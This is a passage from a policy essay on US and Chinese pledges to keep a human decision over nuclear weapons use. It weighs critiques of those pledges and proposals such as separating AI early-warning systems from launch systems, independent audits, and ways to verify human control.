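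The Arms Control Association reported that China, in a white paper of November 2025, said it was improving its strategic early warning and its command and control. These improvements are compatible with the Lima statement, since better warning need not involve AI and a person can still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But China's public promise does not cover the part of the system where AI is most likely to appear.

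Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow autonomous launch, though they have made no formal commitments to renounce it. That is a fair description of the position in early December 2026. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Is a cheap promise worth having?

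Critics complain that leaders have renounced a use of AI they never wanted. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Lima statement "low-hanging fruit" because fully autonomous nuclear weapons were unlikely anyway. AI Frontiers also considers leaders unwilling to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This is largely right about what Lima revealed of the two leaders' intentions, but it is less convincing as a reason not to bother with such promises. If Beijing had considered the promise worthless, it would have had little reason to withhold it for so long. The temptation to break the promise may also grow. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and a future leader facing defeat might care more about that than Biden or Xi did in 2024. A government can easily make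 a promise while it has no wish to break it, then find it awkward to abandon when circumstances change. This is how tying hands should work, although a Chinese leader faces no free press or opposition party that could punish a reversal, so most of the punishment would have to come from abroad.

Daniels has not published a reply to this criticism of the nuclear pledges. The closest he comes is a general argument, made with Imbrie and Toner, that signals are necessary even when they are noisy and that governments should use them as one tool within a wider strategy. On that view, Lima would be worth having if it led to further measures, but two years later it has led to very little.

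Klare, Liang and Shanahan make the more serious complaint that a promise about the final decision does not cover what the leader hears beforehand. The 2022 texts include the word "informing", but this only partly answers the complaint while the word's scope remains undefined.

Supporters of the pledges therefore want governments to add detail. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards. As one safeguard, Klare and Liang propose that nuclear powers separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch, and require a person to translate the output of the first into input for the second. A mistake by warning software could then not pass directly to the launch systems, though it could still mislead the person.

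Kimball wants the armed forces to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. These would be what *Decoding Intentions* calls installment costs, since a government would have to keep paying for the audits and accepting the intrusion. They would be better evidence of its intentions than another summit declaration. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author each discuss steps the two countries could take, so at least some of this conversation continues outside government.

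The case for declarations is weakest on verification. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. It let inspectors visit bases and count the warheads on selected missiles. Inspectors can't check software in the same way, because a government could show them one version and run another, or install an update the day after the visit. Full access to the code might settle more questions, but no nuclear power would let a rival study its warning system for weaknesses. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* also treats the difficulty of verification as a problem for any international agreement to restrict AI.

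Perry World House considers some of the obstacles overstated. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not become obsolete as fast as the latest commercial model. Much of the technology also comes from private companies, and an agreement could refer to their standards and testing practices, which are already partly public. Both points make an agreement easier to write, but they are much less help in verifying that a classified warning system complies with it.

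Governments could instead try to verify the human arrangements around the software. They might exchange information about who reviews a warning, or invite foreign officers to watch an exercise in which a crew receives a false alarm and rejects it. Such an exercise would be weak evidence of how crews normally act, because a government could stage it. But keeping up the pretence would cost money for staff, training and separate facilities, and more people would know enough to expose it.

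Daniels, Imbrie and Toner make a more modest proposal that does not depend on inspection. They suggest that policymakers include costly signals in tabletop exercises and in focused dialogues with allies and competitors, so that each side can test its assumptions about what the other means. For NC3, American and Chinese officials could work through a hypothetical false alarm and discuss what evidence would convince each side that a person on the other side was still checking the machine.
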